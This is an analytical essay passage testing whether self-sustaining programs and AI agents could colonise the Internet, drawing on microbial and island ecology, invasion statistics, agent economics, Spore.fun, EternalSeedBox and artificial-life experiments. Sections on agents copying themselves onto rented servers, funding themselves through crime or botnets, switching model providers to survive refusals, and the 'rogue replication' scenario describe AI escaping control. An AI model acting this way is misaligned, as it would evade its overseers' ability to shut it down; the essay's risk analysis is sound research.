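Antarctic soils are a less certain case. Researchers could find no microbial DNA in about a fifth of the 204 samples they collected along the Shackleton Glacier. Those samples came mostly from high, dry and salty ground. Noah Fierer, one of the team, told The Antarctic Sun that microbes can tolerate cold, salt or lack of water separately, and that the barrier is probably the combination. Science News' *Missing Antarctic microbes raise thorny questions about the search for aliens* reported that, as far as he knew, nobody had found such soils before.

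Fierer also asked how anyone could prove a negative. Jacqueline Goordial, a microbiologist who had studied similar soils in Antarctica's University Valley, told National Geographic that she was not fully convinced these soils were lifeless. Researchers in University Valley had grown a few bacteria and fungi from the permanently frozen ground, but had detected no activity at the valley's natural temperatures. More recently, *Active microbiota persist in dry permafrost and active layer from Elephant Head* reported active microbes in equally dry frozen ground elsewhere in Antarctica. Kish points out that standard methods often cannot distinguish dead cells from dormant ones, and that some microbes live too slowly to measure.

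This uncertainty affects premise 2 in both directions. We may miss a few living cells in soil that seems empty, or find living cells in soil where no population grows. Seeds, spores and dried microbes can survive in places where they could never reproduce. Cloud water contains about 100 to 100,000 microbial cells per millilitre, but many of them are dormant and being carried elsewhere.

### How new ground fills up

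Life colonises new places through simple processes. Organisms release enormous numbers of offspring, and wind, water and animals scatter them, whether or not they land somewhere suitable. Nearly all of those that land in a strange place die. If a few survive and reproduce, natural selection can make their descendants better adapted to the new conditions. The archaea around Dallol are an example of this adaptation. They come from many branches of the archaeal family tree, several of which probably adapted to salt independently.

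The volcanic island of Surtsey, which rose from the sea south of Iceland between 1963 and 1967, let biologists watch colonisation from the beginning. Magnússon, Wasowicz and Magnússon (2022), in *Vascular plant colonisation, distribution and vegetation development on Surtsey during 1965–2015*, describe how researchers divided the island into hectare squares and recorded where each species first appeared. (Vascular plants are those with internal vessels for water, which includes nearly all familiar plants except mosses.)

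The first was sea rocket, a shore plant, in 1965. Its seeds float, and they probably came from the island of Heimaey, 18 km away, or from the Icelandic mainland, 32 km away. For the first few years every plant died before spring. According to *Colonization of the Land* on surtsey.is, sand buried them or winter waves washed them away. Sea sandwort was the first species to live through a winter, in 1968–69. It set seed in 1971 and now probably numbers in the millions.

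Most other plants became established only after birds did. Gulls began to nest in a colony on the island in 1985, and *Colonization and ecosystem development on Surtsey volcanic island, Iceland* estimates that they bring 45 to 50 kg of nitrogen per hectare to their colony each year, while the bare ground around it gets 1 or 2 kg from the air. The birds also carried seeds. A wave of new plant species arrived over two decades, including some that had blown in on the wind and now had enough nutrients to grow.

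Plants colonised Surtsey quickly. By 2013 it had more than twice as many plant species as any comparable island nearby, Magnússon (2014) reports. But the number of species alive there peaked at 65 in 2007 and then declined. By 2016 botanists had found 74 species in all, of which 60 were still alive on the island and 39 had self-sustaining populations. Coltsfoot, found in 2019, was the first new species since 2015, according to Iceland Monitor's *Surtsey* (2019).

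Surtsey supports premise 2 better than the extreme environments do, because it was plainly habitable and started with no plants. Its colonisation depended on seeds arriving for decades from populations on nearby shores, and on one group of colonists making the ground suitable for others.

### Most arrivals fail

People have carried thousands of species to new countries, and many have died out there, which seems at first to contradict the premise. Jeschke (2012) gives a version of the tens rule, a rule of thumb from the 1980s, in which about 10 per cent of species get through each successive step of an invasion. If people released a hundred foreign species, about ten would establish lasting populations, and about one of those would spread widely.

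Later studies of animals found much higher success rates than the tens rule predicts. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) covers freshwater fish, birds and mammals that people had moved between the two continents. About half of the introduced species established themselves, and about half of those spread. That is about 25 in every hundred introduced species, whereas the tens rule predicts one. *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders* (Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues, 2012) counts 206 successful and 165 failed introductions of amphibians, a success rate of 56 per cent. For reptiles it counts 560 successes and 641 failures, a rate of 47 per cent.

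These rates are probably too high because databases miss many failures, such as a pet lizard that escapes and dies. Unusually complete records of birds released in Hawaii and Britain suggest that these omissions do inflate the success rates in other studies. The true rate also varies with the kind of organism and the number of individuals released.

Even if the tens rule were right, it would not count for much against premise 2. The rule concerns the chance that a given species will succeed, whereas the premise only requires that some species eventually does. If every arrival has an independent chance *p* of establishing itself, the chance that at least one of *n* arrivals succeeds is

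1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 10 per cent, the chance that at least one arrival succeeds is 65 per cent after ten arrivals and more than 99.9 per cent after a hundred. Many introduced species also fail because the habitat is already full, with native species using the resources the newcomers need.

The calculation does not hold if all the arrivals fail for the same reason. At Dallol, *p* is zero or close to it for every microbe that blows in, so the number of arrivals makes no difference. This matters for software because copies of a program are much more alike than the seeds of different plants. If one copy fails because of a defence that every computer has, a million identical copies will fail too.

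### Colonisation is not origin

All of these examples begin with organisms that already existed somewhere else. Surtsey's plants came from Iceland and its neighbouring islands, and the microbes that fall into Dallol's pools come from other lakes and soils. All known organisms share one ancestry, so a single lineage has spread across the Earth, from the ocean trenches to the mountain tops. This shows how well life spreads once it exists, but provides almost no evidence about how readily life begins.

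Life has colonised new places many times but, on present evidence, originated only once. Other origins may have occurred, since a second form of life could have died out, or the first could have eaten it, without leaving any trace.

The Internet is more like the Earth before life began than like Surtsey, because there is no living software nearby to spread to it. But people can write replicators on purpose, so premise 4 doesn't depend on how readily life arises from chemicals. That question is more relevant to whether self-copying programs can appear by chance in random code, as they have in some experiments.

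### What a single origin can tell us

Advocates of inevitability sometimes take life's early appearance on Earth as proof that life arises easily. The inference has some force, because if life were extremely improbable, one might expect it to have taken longer to appear. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (Brewer, 2008) describes earlier work which concluded, with 95 per cent confidence, that the probability of life arising was above 13 per cent.

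People can only find themselves on a planet where life arose, so its presence on Earth doesn't show how often life arises. If only one planet in the universe had intelligent inhabitants, they would still know of one planet with life. The early start of life on Earth is subject to a similar bias. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, life has to start early for anyone to be around to notice, however rarely it starts.

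A simplified calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose that life arises at a constant average rate λ, that it must begin within a time *T* to leave enough time for observers to evolve, and that it actually began within a shorter time *t*. Given that observers exist, the probability of a start that early is

(1 − e^(−λ*t*)) ÷ (1 − e^(−λ*T*)).

This probability is close to 1 if λ is very high. If λ is extremely low, it is close to *t* ÷ *T*, and it never falls below that. If *t* is half a billion years and *T* is one and a half billion, for example, an early start is almost certain when life arises readily and has a probability of one in three when life hardly ever arises. With these illustrative values, observing an early start therefore favours the possibility that life arises readily by a factor of three at most.

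Published analyses with more careful models reach similar conclusions. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, found that estimates of how readily life begins depend mainly on the prior, meaning how probable one thought the origin of life before looking at the evidence. With reasonable priors, an early start is compatible with life being arbitrarily rare. They assumed three different values for how long intelligence takes to evolve. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, estimated that timescale together with the rate at which life begins, using priors meant to favour neither a rapid nor a slow origin. Using the oldest microfossils as evidence, he found that a typically rapid origin is at least 2.8 times as probable as a slow one.

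A factor of 2.8 is modest. Someone who began by thinking a slow origin a thousand times more probable than a rapid one would still think it about 360 times more probable. Spiegel and Turner say that a single example of life with a separate origin, on the Earth or anywhere else, would be much stronger evidence.

Evidence about the Internet does not have this bias, because people would be here to look for living software whether or not it had appeared. Each year that they look and find none therefore counts against the idea that it arises easily. How much it counts depends on how likely they would have been to notice living software if it existed.

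### The version of premise 2 that survives

The evidence supports a narrower rule than the argument's. If living things already exist within reach of a place, keep arriving in large numbers and some variety, and can survive there or adapt by small steps, some will almost certainly establish a population, given enough time. Surtsey met these conditions within a few years of its appearance, and most of the Earth's surface has met them for a very long time. No well-documented place seems to have met them for long and stayed lifeless.

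An environment can have plentiful resources and still remain closed to every organism that reaches it, if none can adapt to it by small steps. Dallol's brine contains water, and the sunlight above it could power a rich community of microbes. But apparently no sequence of workable changes leads from an organism that tolerates salt to one that tolerates salt and strong acid together. The Internet could be closed to living software in the same way, because ordinary code breaks so easily when it is changed.

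The rule doesn't cover the appearance of a founder or deliberate removal, so premises 4 and 5 also need separate arguments. If a founder did appear and nobody removed its copies, the history of life would give good reason to expect those copies to turn up on any reachable machine where they could run.

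## What the Internet offers a program that must support itself

Premise 3 is that the Internet supplies what a wild program needs to keep going. The Internet contains a great deal of computing power, but that isn't enough, because a program would have to get hold of some of it and keep it. Dallol's pools have plenty of water and sunlight and still seem to support no life. The history of life cannot show whether the Internet has many machines that could sustain a wild program, or hardly any.

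### Energy, matter and space

Processor time is the closest thing a program has to sunlight. A processor can do a certain amount of work each second, and any capacity left unused in that second is lost. Memory and storage are more like space, because two programs can't occupy the same part at once. Bandwidth, the rate at which a connection carries data, limits how fast copies can travel, much as winds and currents limit how fast seeds can. Matter has no good counterpart, because a new copy of a program only rearranges existing memory, while a plant has to find nitrogen to build its seeds.

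Money can buy all of these things, and unlike processor time, it can be saved for later, much as an animal stores energy as fat. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a system of programs that use no AI and share freely licensed videos from rented servers. Each server costs €98 for 30 days, so every €3.27 in a program's Bitcoin wallet keeps it running for another day.

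*Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (Madhavapeddy, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) instead compares each computer or other connected device to a living cell, its processor and memory to the working parts of the cell, and worms to viruses. In this comparison, a wild program moves into something that already has a use for its own energy, unlike the plants of Surtsey, which settled on bare ground.

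### Unused is not unclaimed

Nearly every machine on the Internet has an owner who can switch it off. Unlike a seed on fresh lava, which takes sunlight that nobody wanted, a program running overnight on an idle office computer takes processor time that the company has bought. It also leaves traces, such as a warmer machine or a higher electricity bill, and the company can erase it without giving a reason. Cloud companies leave even less unclaimed computing for such a program to use, because they charge by the hour and know which machines they have rented out.

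Madhavapeddy and colleagues point out that computers on the Internet tend to need somebody to manage each one if they are to stay connected and secure, whereas in the wild the supply of food and nutrients regulates a population. This is the strongest objection to premise 3. A weed gets sunlight whether or not the farmer wants it there, but a processor runs only while somebody keeps powering it, and that person usually has some say in what it does.

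Neglect is one of two things that weaken the objection. Infected machines can lie dormant for years, according to the same paper, and some old household devices no longer get security updates from their makers. The owner keeps paying for the electricity without checking what the device is doing, so these devices are about the closest thing the Internet has to unclaimed ground. Most are too weak to run a large AI model, though they could hold a worm or an agent's instructions. They also eventually fail, and their replacements may be harder to break into.

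Most computers run one of a handful of operating systems, so a program that can get into one machine may be able to get into millions of others. But for the same reason, a single update can shut the program out of all of them.

The other exception is a market in which the seller doesn't ask who is buying. EternalSeedBox is designed to rent its servers from SporeStack, a company that takes payment in Bitcoin and doesn't require even an email address. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes networks on which people rent out spare processors to anyone who pays in cryptocurrency. Some of these machines have a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the chip that even the owner of the hardware can't look into. The owner can still shut the machine down, but has little reason to, because the tenant pays and the owner can't tell whether it is a business or a stray program.

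Such a landlord is much like the power company that unknowingly keeps a program running, and a program that lived this way could count as wild. But the market is narrow. EternalSeedBox can rent only from SporeStack, and Dogariu and Pouwelse accept that if SporeStack raised its prices, the whole population would reproduce more slowly.

Ownership therefore doesn't prevent a program from living on the Internet, but the program must either take resources without permission or earn money to buy them.

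### Taking

People have long used software to take computing resources from others. The security company Rapid7 (2012) quoted the operator of a botnet, a set of hijacked devices that work together, as saying that it had about 10,000 machines and was used partly to mine bitcoin. Mining turns processor time into money. The operator kept the coins, but a program with its own wallet could in principle have kept them.

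A program that runs on machines it has broken into pays nothing for them, so it needs no minimum income to survive. Its survival depends on whether it enters new machines faster than owners remove it from old ones, and the record of botnets is more relevant to that question than any economic argument.

An agent could also combine the two livelihoods, getting its money by fraud and then renting its servers legitimately. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper about AI systems that might fund themselves, that an agent released for a harmless purpose could drift into crime simply because crime paid better.

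### Buying, and the break-even point

An agent that buys its resources survives if its income covers its costs. Qu and colleagues write the condition as

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries),

where E[*R*] is the income the agent can expect over some period and the terms on the right are its costs over the same period. The last term covers work that the agent has to do again because it failed the first time, and for an unreliable agent it could be large.

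*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a forum post by a researcher at a French AI safety centre, turns this into a forecast. It assumes that a processor costs $1 an hour. An AI that can steadily earn that much would start something like exponential growth, which would probably level off and leave a population that persists like an endemic virus. A dollar an hour is a fair guess for a cheap agent, since Qu and colleagues report about the same running cost for MiniMax M2.5, a model from early 2026.

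Suppose an agent pays $24 a day for its processor and earns $30, saving $6 a day. If a copy costs $60 to start, the agent can afford one every ten days. If the copies do equally well, the population doubles every ten days, and one agent becomes 1,024 after 100 days.

That can't go on, because the copies compete for the same customers. Suppose customers spend a total of $24,000 a day on the work these agents can do. Up to 800 agents can earn $30 a day each, but with more agents than that, average earnings fall below $30.

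| Number of agents | Daily earnings of each | Daily surplus of each | Days to save for a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $30.00 | $6.00 | 10 |
| 800 | $30.00 | $6.00 | 10 |
| 900 | $26.67 | $2.67 | 22.5 |
| 960 | $25.00 | $1.00 | 60 |
| 1,000 | $24.00 | $0 | Never |

Growth stops at 1,000 agents, when each earns exactly what it costs to run. This is the carrying capacity, the largest population the environment's resources can support. Here it equals the customers' total spending divided by the cost of running one agent.

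The table leaves out shutdowns. Qu and colleagues add that a lineage lasts only if it starts new copies faster than people shut them down. If hosts close a fraction *d* of the accounts each day, and the agents lose whatever money was in them, the survivors must replace these losses, so each has to earn 24 + 60*d* dollars a day to keep the population steady. When hosts close one account in twenty each day, each agent must earn $27, and the carrying capacity falls from 1,000 to about 890. Above one in ten, the population dies out even though every agent is profitable until its account is closed.

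Survival also depends on luck. An agent that has $60 and spends $24 a day runs out of money and dies after two and a half days without work, whatever its average income. In one of the EternalSeedBox simulations, the average program received far more than its rent, but the money arrived unevenly, and about 160 of the 270 programs lasted less than 80 simulated days.

Competition from agents that have owners may be the biggest problem. Advocates of this route rely on agents being able to undercut human freelancers, because agents don't have to buy food. But a company's agent can undercut wild agents too. It doesn't have to hide, it can get computing at bulk rates, and a person fixes it when it breaks. If companies' agents did the same work for the equivalent of $20 a day, the price would fall towards $20, and the carrying capacity for wild agents that cost $24 a day to run would be zero. Cheaper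 computing wouldn't help, because it would be cheaper for owned agents too. Wild agents would need work that owned agents can't or won't do, which again suggests crime, or customers who value something that no company will sell them.

### From earning to copying

The LessWrong essay about Agent A, an imaginary freelance programmer that starts with $50, is the clearest statement of this route. It also accounts for crowding. Six months into the story, Agent A has thousands of descendants, the freelance websites have too many bidders, and some lineages die out while others start their own businesses. The argument's weak point is the earlier step from an agent that can earn a surplus to one that uses it to make copies of itself.

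The owner of an agent that clears $6 a day can spend that money on making copies of the agent or keep it. Qu and colleagues describe three ways an agent and its copies might hold their money. They could all share one wallet with their developer, each could pay the developer a kind of tax, or each could keep everything it earned. Qu and colleagues expect the first two arrangements to appear sooner, because developers profit from them. A developer who controls the shared wallet can stop all the agents from making more copies by emptying it.

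Defenders of the essay can answer that they don't need most agents to copy themselves. If a thousand agents make money and one of them spends it on copies, that one will have all the descendants. That much is right, and somebody will surely tell an agent to copy itself. COAI Research's *Position* describes Automaton, an open-source agent from a group called Conway Research. The group advertises it as able to improve and copy itself, and it is supposed to stop existing if it can't pay. But as with Agent A, the copying comes from a person's design, and profit only removes an obstacle. Whether agents that can afford copies will make them depends on who builds the agents, which is a matter for premise 4.

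Each copy must also earn enough to support itself, as its parent did. If Agent A earned well because it had one loyal client, a copy of it would have no client.

### Agents that rent their intelligence

In the example so far, the processor is the agent's main expense. A harness-only replicator has a different budget because it pays someone else to run the model.

The LessWrong essay on self-copying agent personalities uses OpenClaw, a harness that anyone can download for free. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another are small, about 50 kilobytes in total. Even with a long history attached, they would probably be less than a millionth of the size of a large model's weights. In the essay's example, a user called Alice tells her agent to copy itself before she goes to sleep. The agent uses her login to rent a server, installs OpenClaw on it, sends over its files and starts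 the second agent.

According to the essay, present models can easily do all this, and since some hosts give away small servers, a copy could cost next to nothing to start. Keeping it running costs money, because every decision it makes is a request to a model. The company that runs the model can read the request, charge for it or refuse it. In this respect the company has more power over the agent than a host has, because moving to another host doesn't help an agent whose requests to the model are refused.

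If one company refuses to serve an agent, the essay notes, the agent can switch to another company's model, including open-weight models, which many companies could run. Some sellers of model access take cryptocurrency, so the agent wouldn't need a bank account. An agent that works with only one model is like a parasite with a single host species, since one decision can end it, while an agent that works with twenty could survive nineteen refusals if the remaining model was good enough for it to support itself. According to the essay, shutting down such agents could be anywhere from simple to very difficult, and the hardest case would be an open-weight model on hosting that no single company controls. People could also try to stop agents by targeting their servers, their money, or security flaws in the harness.

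### Spore.fun

The closest thing to a trial of this on the real Internet began on 25 December 2024, when Marvin Tong and a team at Phala Network launched Spore.fun, a contest in which AI agents would have to finance themselves and reproduce, or die. Phala Network rents out sealed processors of the kind described above. Hu and Rong followed the contest for about four months. They read the original agent's 17,214 posts on the social network X, traced the agents' transactions and interviewed developers.

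At birth, each agent issued a memecoin, a cryptocurrency token that people buy mainly because they hope its price will go up. It promoted the token on X and used the proceeds to pay for its computing. If the total value of its tokens reached $500,000, it could reproduce. The software copied the parent's settings, such as how often it posted, with random changes, and started a child with its own wallet and token. An agent that didn't reach the target within a set time, for example two weeks, was designed to destroy itself.

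The copying worked, and the original agent had two children, called Adam and Eve. The next three generations had six, four and one members. By 18 May 2025, all thirteen descendants were dead and only the original was left. Its tokens were worth $1.1 million on paper, and its wallet held about $114,000. The wallet's balance would have paid for the $24-a-day processor in the example for 13 years, if the agent could have spent all of it.

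The money came from speculators during a craze. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that large sums flowed into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost at once. Agents that depend on a craze do well only while it lasts. The breeding rule made this worse because it rewarded a high token price instead of a steady income. An agent that only covered its costs for two weeks would still have had to destroy itself.

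The agents also had predators, traders and automated bots known as snipers, which watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought up a child's tokens as soon as they appeared, before ordinary buyers could. The first remedy was to spread the money over seven possible launches and keep whichever one the snipers had touched least. A later one was to stage several launches at random and announce the token only when the buying looked natural. Programmers wrote these remedies, so the agents' side wasn't evolving, although Hu and Rong call the contest a co-evolutionary arms race.

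People were involved at nearly every other point too. They bought the tokens, and the developers could switch off any agent. X limited how much the agents could post and could have suspended their accounts. Hu and Rong ask whether agents that need constant protection are really evolving in the wild. Spore.fun showed that software can hold real money, pay for its own computing with it and start funded copies on the open Internet, but it didn't find a lasting source of income.

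### What agents have earned

Spore.fun depended on one unusual market, so ordinary work might be a better guide. Figures are scarce, because people who publish an agent's income seldom publish its costs. Qu and colleagues complain that hardly any research test measures both. They cite a developer's LinkedIn post about an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That is roughly $29 a day, enough to cover the $24 in the example if the costs were that low and the readers kept coming. They also cite a 2025 test in which the best agents completed only 2.5 per cent of a set of freelance projects. Agents have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence of what they could earn now.

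The best-known attempt of 2026 is a Japanese project that gave six agents $600 each. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* says that five ran out of money, while the sixth, called Sami, was still running after five months, supported by programming bounties, other paid jobs and book sales. The article is a software vendor's newsletter and relies on a single thread on X. It also says that the agents had no instructions, which conflicts with posts published in Sami's own name. One of these, sami openlife's *I'm an AI Agent Who Submitted 4 Bounty PRs in One Night*, says that a human gave the agent access to a GitHub account and told it to make money. The four submissions were for bounties of $50 to $200 each, but submitting them did not guarantee payment.

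Another post, signed sami, gives a plausible account of an agent whose settings woke it every five minutes, or 288 times a day, to look for tasks. The checks that found nothing to do used up 85 per cent of its budget. A seed can wait years for rain using very little energy, but an agent that rents its server and its model pays while it waits, unless somebody has designed it to sleep cheaply and arranged for something to wake it. A similar post by Fortune Cat, in *Surviving as an AI Agent*, reports about $7.61 of credit left after more than 230 hours, but doesn't make clear how much of the money spent had been earned.

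Other agents have handled much larger sums that belonged to somebody else. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded real cryptocurrency with users' money for 21 days in February and March 2026. Together they called their model 7.5 million times, or about a hundred times a day each. *Agentic Trading* (2026) calculates the yearly cost of an agent's decisions by multiplying the number of trading days by the decisions per day and the price of each decision. At an illustrative one cent per decision, a hundred decisions a day cost $365 a year, so an agent with $1,000 to invest would need a return of 36.5 per cent just to cover that cost. An agent with $100,000 would need less than half a per cent. Trading therefore suits agents that already have a lot of money, which so far has come from people.

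Gifts are another source of income. In 2025, agents in an experiment called the AI Village raised $2,000 for charity, although AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* found the Internet "at least somewhat hostile to agents". The investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in Bitcoin to Terminal of Truths, a chatbot that began as an art project. Neither case shows that an agent could live on donations for long, and Terminal of Truths was a novelty, so large numbers of later chatbots couldn't repeat its success.

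Attempts to build self-supporting programs without AI go back further. *Dollynator*, from the Delft file-sharing project Tribler, carries other people's Internet traffic anonymously, sells the credits it earns for Bitcoin, and buys a server for a copy of itself when it has enough. Johan Pouwelse, who leads the work, told the news site TorrentFreak that the bots would sell bandwidth "to survive another month". He also co-wrote a paper on EternalSeedBox, a later program with a similar aim. The paper calls EternalSeedBox the first self-copying program to get its hardware through a commercial market, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Dollynator.

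EternalSeedBox has the best published financial accounts of any of these systems, but they come from a simulation. Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real code with imitation Bitcoin and an imitation SporeStack. When they gave the first program the equivalent of €10,000 and no income, it grew into a population of 33 within 25 simulated days, and the last one died on day 153. The budget explains this outcome, since €10,000 buys 3,061 days of server time, or about 93 days for each of 33 programs. With an income, the population stayed at roughly 40 to 80 for most of 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. But Dogariu and Pouwelse supplied that income themselves and set it at ten times the rent, partly because their imitation Bitcoin network lost about half of all payments.

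They leave open whether anyone would pay in real life. The system's storage costs €241 per terabyte per month, about ten times the commercial price, so its customers would have to be people whose files no ordinary company will host. The system is also not fully independent, because every program checks a central code repository once a minute and installs whatever it finds. Whoever controls the repository can therefore rewrite or shut down the entire population.

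Some forecasters expected much more by now. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario in which self-copying AIs escape human control, had the first of them appearing in mid-2026 and about 100,000 running by November, 70 per cent of them seeking income. By the start of December, no one had found a population close to that size. Even at $24 a day each, those 70,000 income-seekers would have needed about $613 million a year to keep running, all of it from people who paid them or lost money to them.

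## Whether living programs can arise and evolve without a designer

Premise 4 is that a first self-sustaining program will appear. Somebody could write one, but in several experiments programs have begun to copy themselves without being written to do so. If replicators form readily wherever there is computing power, the first self-sustaining program on the Internet could arise without a careless or malicious engineer. Similar experiments also show what happens to replicators over many generations, which matters for premise 5.

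Nils Barricelli ran the earliest experiments of this kind in the 1950s, with self-copying numbers. At each step, every number copied itself to a location in memory that depended on its value. Other rules determined what happened when two numbers landed in the same place. Some numbers formed groups that reproduced together, which Barricelli called symbioorganisms. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that nobody designed these groups. But Barricelli wrote the rule that made each number copy itself, so his experiments could not show whether copying would arise without such a rule.

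### Replicators from random code

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, left out the copying rule. Their main experiment starts with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programs are in a modified form of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 byte values are instructions, and the computer skips the rest. The instructions can move two pointers along the string, increase or decrease a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a stretch of code.

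The computer then repeats three steps:

1. It picks two programs at random and joins them end to end.
2. It runs the joined string as a single program, for up to 8,192 steps. The instructions act on the string that contains them, so the program can rewrite itself.
3. It cuts the string in half and puts both halves back in the soup.

In most runs the computer also changes a few bytes at random. The set-up doesn't reward copying. But if one string happens to contain a loop that copies the string over its partner, the soup holds two such strings, and each can copy itself over its next partner.

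The researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, for up to 16,000 epochs (rounds of pairing across the soup). They also ran three variations 1,000 times each.

| Start | Random mutation | Epochs | Runs in which replicators took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | Yes | 16,000 | About 40% |
| Random strings, with a fixed sequence of pairings | No | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random strings | Yes | 128 | 0.3% |
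| Random strings and one hand-written replicator | Yes | 128 | 22% |

The short runs test whether the soup contained a replicator from the start, since 128 epochs are long enough for one to take over. The runs with a hand-written replicator show that most working replicators still fail to take over. Half the time, a replicator is the second string in its pair, and the code in the first string may destroy it. Because takeovers were rare in the short runs and common in runs without mutation, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly from programs rewriting themselves and one another.

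Some of the same researchers have since revised that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test that can detect a single replicator before it spreads. It runs a program against random strings five times in a row and checks how many of the program's bytes survive. In a close relative of the original language, the soup went through about 5 million programs on average before the first replicator appeared, while drawing random strings took 29 million. But when about half the bytes in the random strings were instructions, it took only 450,000, and one further adjustment reduced this to 94,000.

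The comparison somewhat favours random search, because a person who understood the language chose those adjustments. Untuned mutation, at about the rate at which bytes change in the soup, needed hundreds of millions of programs. Still, the results suggest that replicators appear in the soup mostly because they are common in this language. If one random string in 29 million is a replicator, about one in 220 starting soups contains one. Interaction matters more for how replicators spread, since they can do so only by overwriting other programs. When Knierim and colleagues stopped the soup from building long sequences out of shorter ones it had already copied, replicators still appeared but did not take over.

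Other systems have produced replicators from random code. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) reports that a search of 3 billion random programs in Avida found 170 that could copy themselves, about one in 18 million. In 1996, A. N. Pargellis obtained replicators from random instructions in a system called Amoeba. He designed a later version so that a random sequence would need nine essential instructions to copy itself. But *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports colonies whose members had only seven, because neighbouring programs shared the pointers that track which instruction to run next. Amoeba has 32 kinds of instruction, so if each essential one had to be of a particular kind, needing two fewer would make a replicator about a thousand times (32²) more likely.

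Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017), in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, found that replicators in Amoeba formed in stages. Some instructions first became more common than others, then short sequences spread through memory, and finally some of these sequences combined into replicators. If replicators form this way in many systems, they are more likely to arise spontaneously than the odds of drawing a whole one at random suggest.

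But replicators do not appear in every computer language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over in almost every run within 1,000 epochs. They also tried SUBLEQ, which has just one instruction, and saw no replicators after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but none appeared there either. When they put a hand-written replicator into a soup of programs in either version, its copies often took over quickly.

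These failures count against the broadest claim drawn from the experiments. In *In the Beginning, There Was Computation* (Nautilus, 2024), Agüera y Arcas writes that the simulations suggest life generally "arises spontaneously whenever conditions permit", and that the conditions seem to be only computation, a source of noise and enough time. SUBLEQ can compute anything other languages can, and the experiments supplied noise. The SUBLEQ soups may have needed more time, but if the time required can exceed the age of the Earth, the claim gives no reason to expect a spontaneous replicator on the Internet in particular.

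### Why the Internet is unlike these soups

The simplest difference is the length of the program that has to appear. In the Brainfuck soup, a replicator is about as rare as a particular sequence of three bytes, which is one in 256³, or about 17 million. Each further byte that must have one exact value makes a program 256 times rarer. If ten billion computers each tested a billion random strings a second for a century, they would test about 3 × 10²⁸ strings, enough to find a program with eleven exact bytes but probably not one with thirteen. A program that can move itself between networked computers usually takes hundreds of bytes. Many of those bytes could vary without harm, and a program might form in stages as in Amoeba, so the real odds are better than this calculation implies. But nobody is running such a search, and computers on the Internet spend almost no time running random code.

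Real computers also lack the features that allow programs in a soup to alter each other. Any string in the soup may overwrite its partner, but an ordinary computer's operating system gives each program its own area of memory and stops it from writing anywhere else. The soup also runs every string as code, while an ordinary computer treats most of what it stores and receives as data. If a photograph happened to contain the instructions for a replicator, the computer would not run them. Worms exploit programming errors that make a computer run data as code, but the people who write them have to find such an error and shape the data to fit it.

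Most random changes to ordinary software either do nothing or break it. The experimental languages tolerate such changes better. Brainfuck, for example, skips bytes it doesn't recognise. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also got replicators from the instruction set of the Z80, a real processor from the 1970s, but they ran it in an emulator that redirected every memory request to somewhere inside the two joined programs. On a modern computer, a program that tried to access memory not assigned to it would normally crash. Computers also check copied files for errors, which removes much of the variation that a population of programs would need to evolve.

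A replicator might arise by accident from software that already works. An update system copies programs to many machines, so a mistake could in principle make it copy itself without limit. Its copies would be nearly identical, though, and its owners would have strong reason to stop it. Agents built on language models are more like the soup in one respect, because text that an agent reads as data can also act as an instruction, and a sentence often still works with a word changed. But people design the agents and the models, so a replicator that arose among them would not be evidence that random code can produce one.

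A spontaneous origin on the Internet is therefore very unlikely, and premise 4 has to rely on people.

### Tierra and Avida

In Tierra, Tom Ray avoided the question of origins by writing the first replicator himself. Tierra's simulated computer had memory for 60,000 instructions. The replicator, which Ray called the ancestor, was 80 instructions long. It measured its own length, reserved a free block of memory, copied itself into the block and started the copy running.

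The simulated computer occasionally flipped a bit in memory or carried out an instruction incorrectly, so some copies differed from their parents. When memory filled up, a routine that Ray called the reaper removed programs from it, starting at the front of a queue. The oldest programs were generally at the front, but a program that kept making errors moved forward and died sooner.

Ray also designed Tierra to make evolution possible. According to Adami's *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, programs in an earlier system by Steen Rasmussen overwrote their neighbours while copying themselves, and the populations soon died out. Tierra let programs read and run each other's code but not alter it. Ray used a small set of instructions, and programs found each other's code by matching patterns, so a mutation was less likely to be fatal than in ordinary machine code. Most mutants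 still could not reproduce, according to Ray's *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology* (1993).

Programs shorter than the ancestor soon appeared, and their shorter length meant they took less time to copy. According to Messenger, a University of Delaware publication, the smallest had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. The largest had more than 23,000, but the larger types quickly went extinct.

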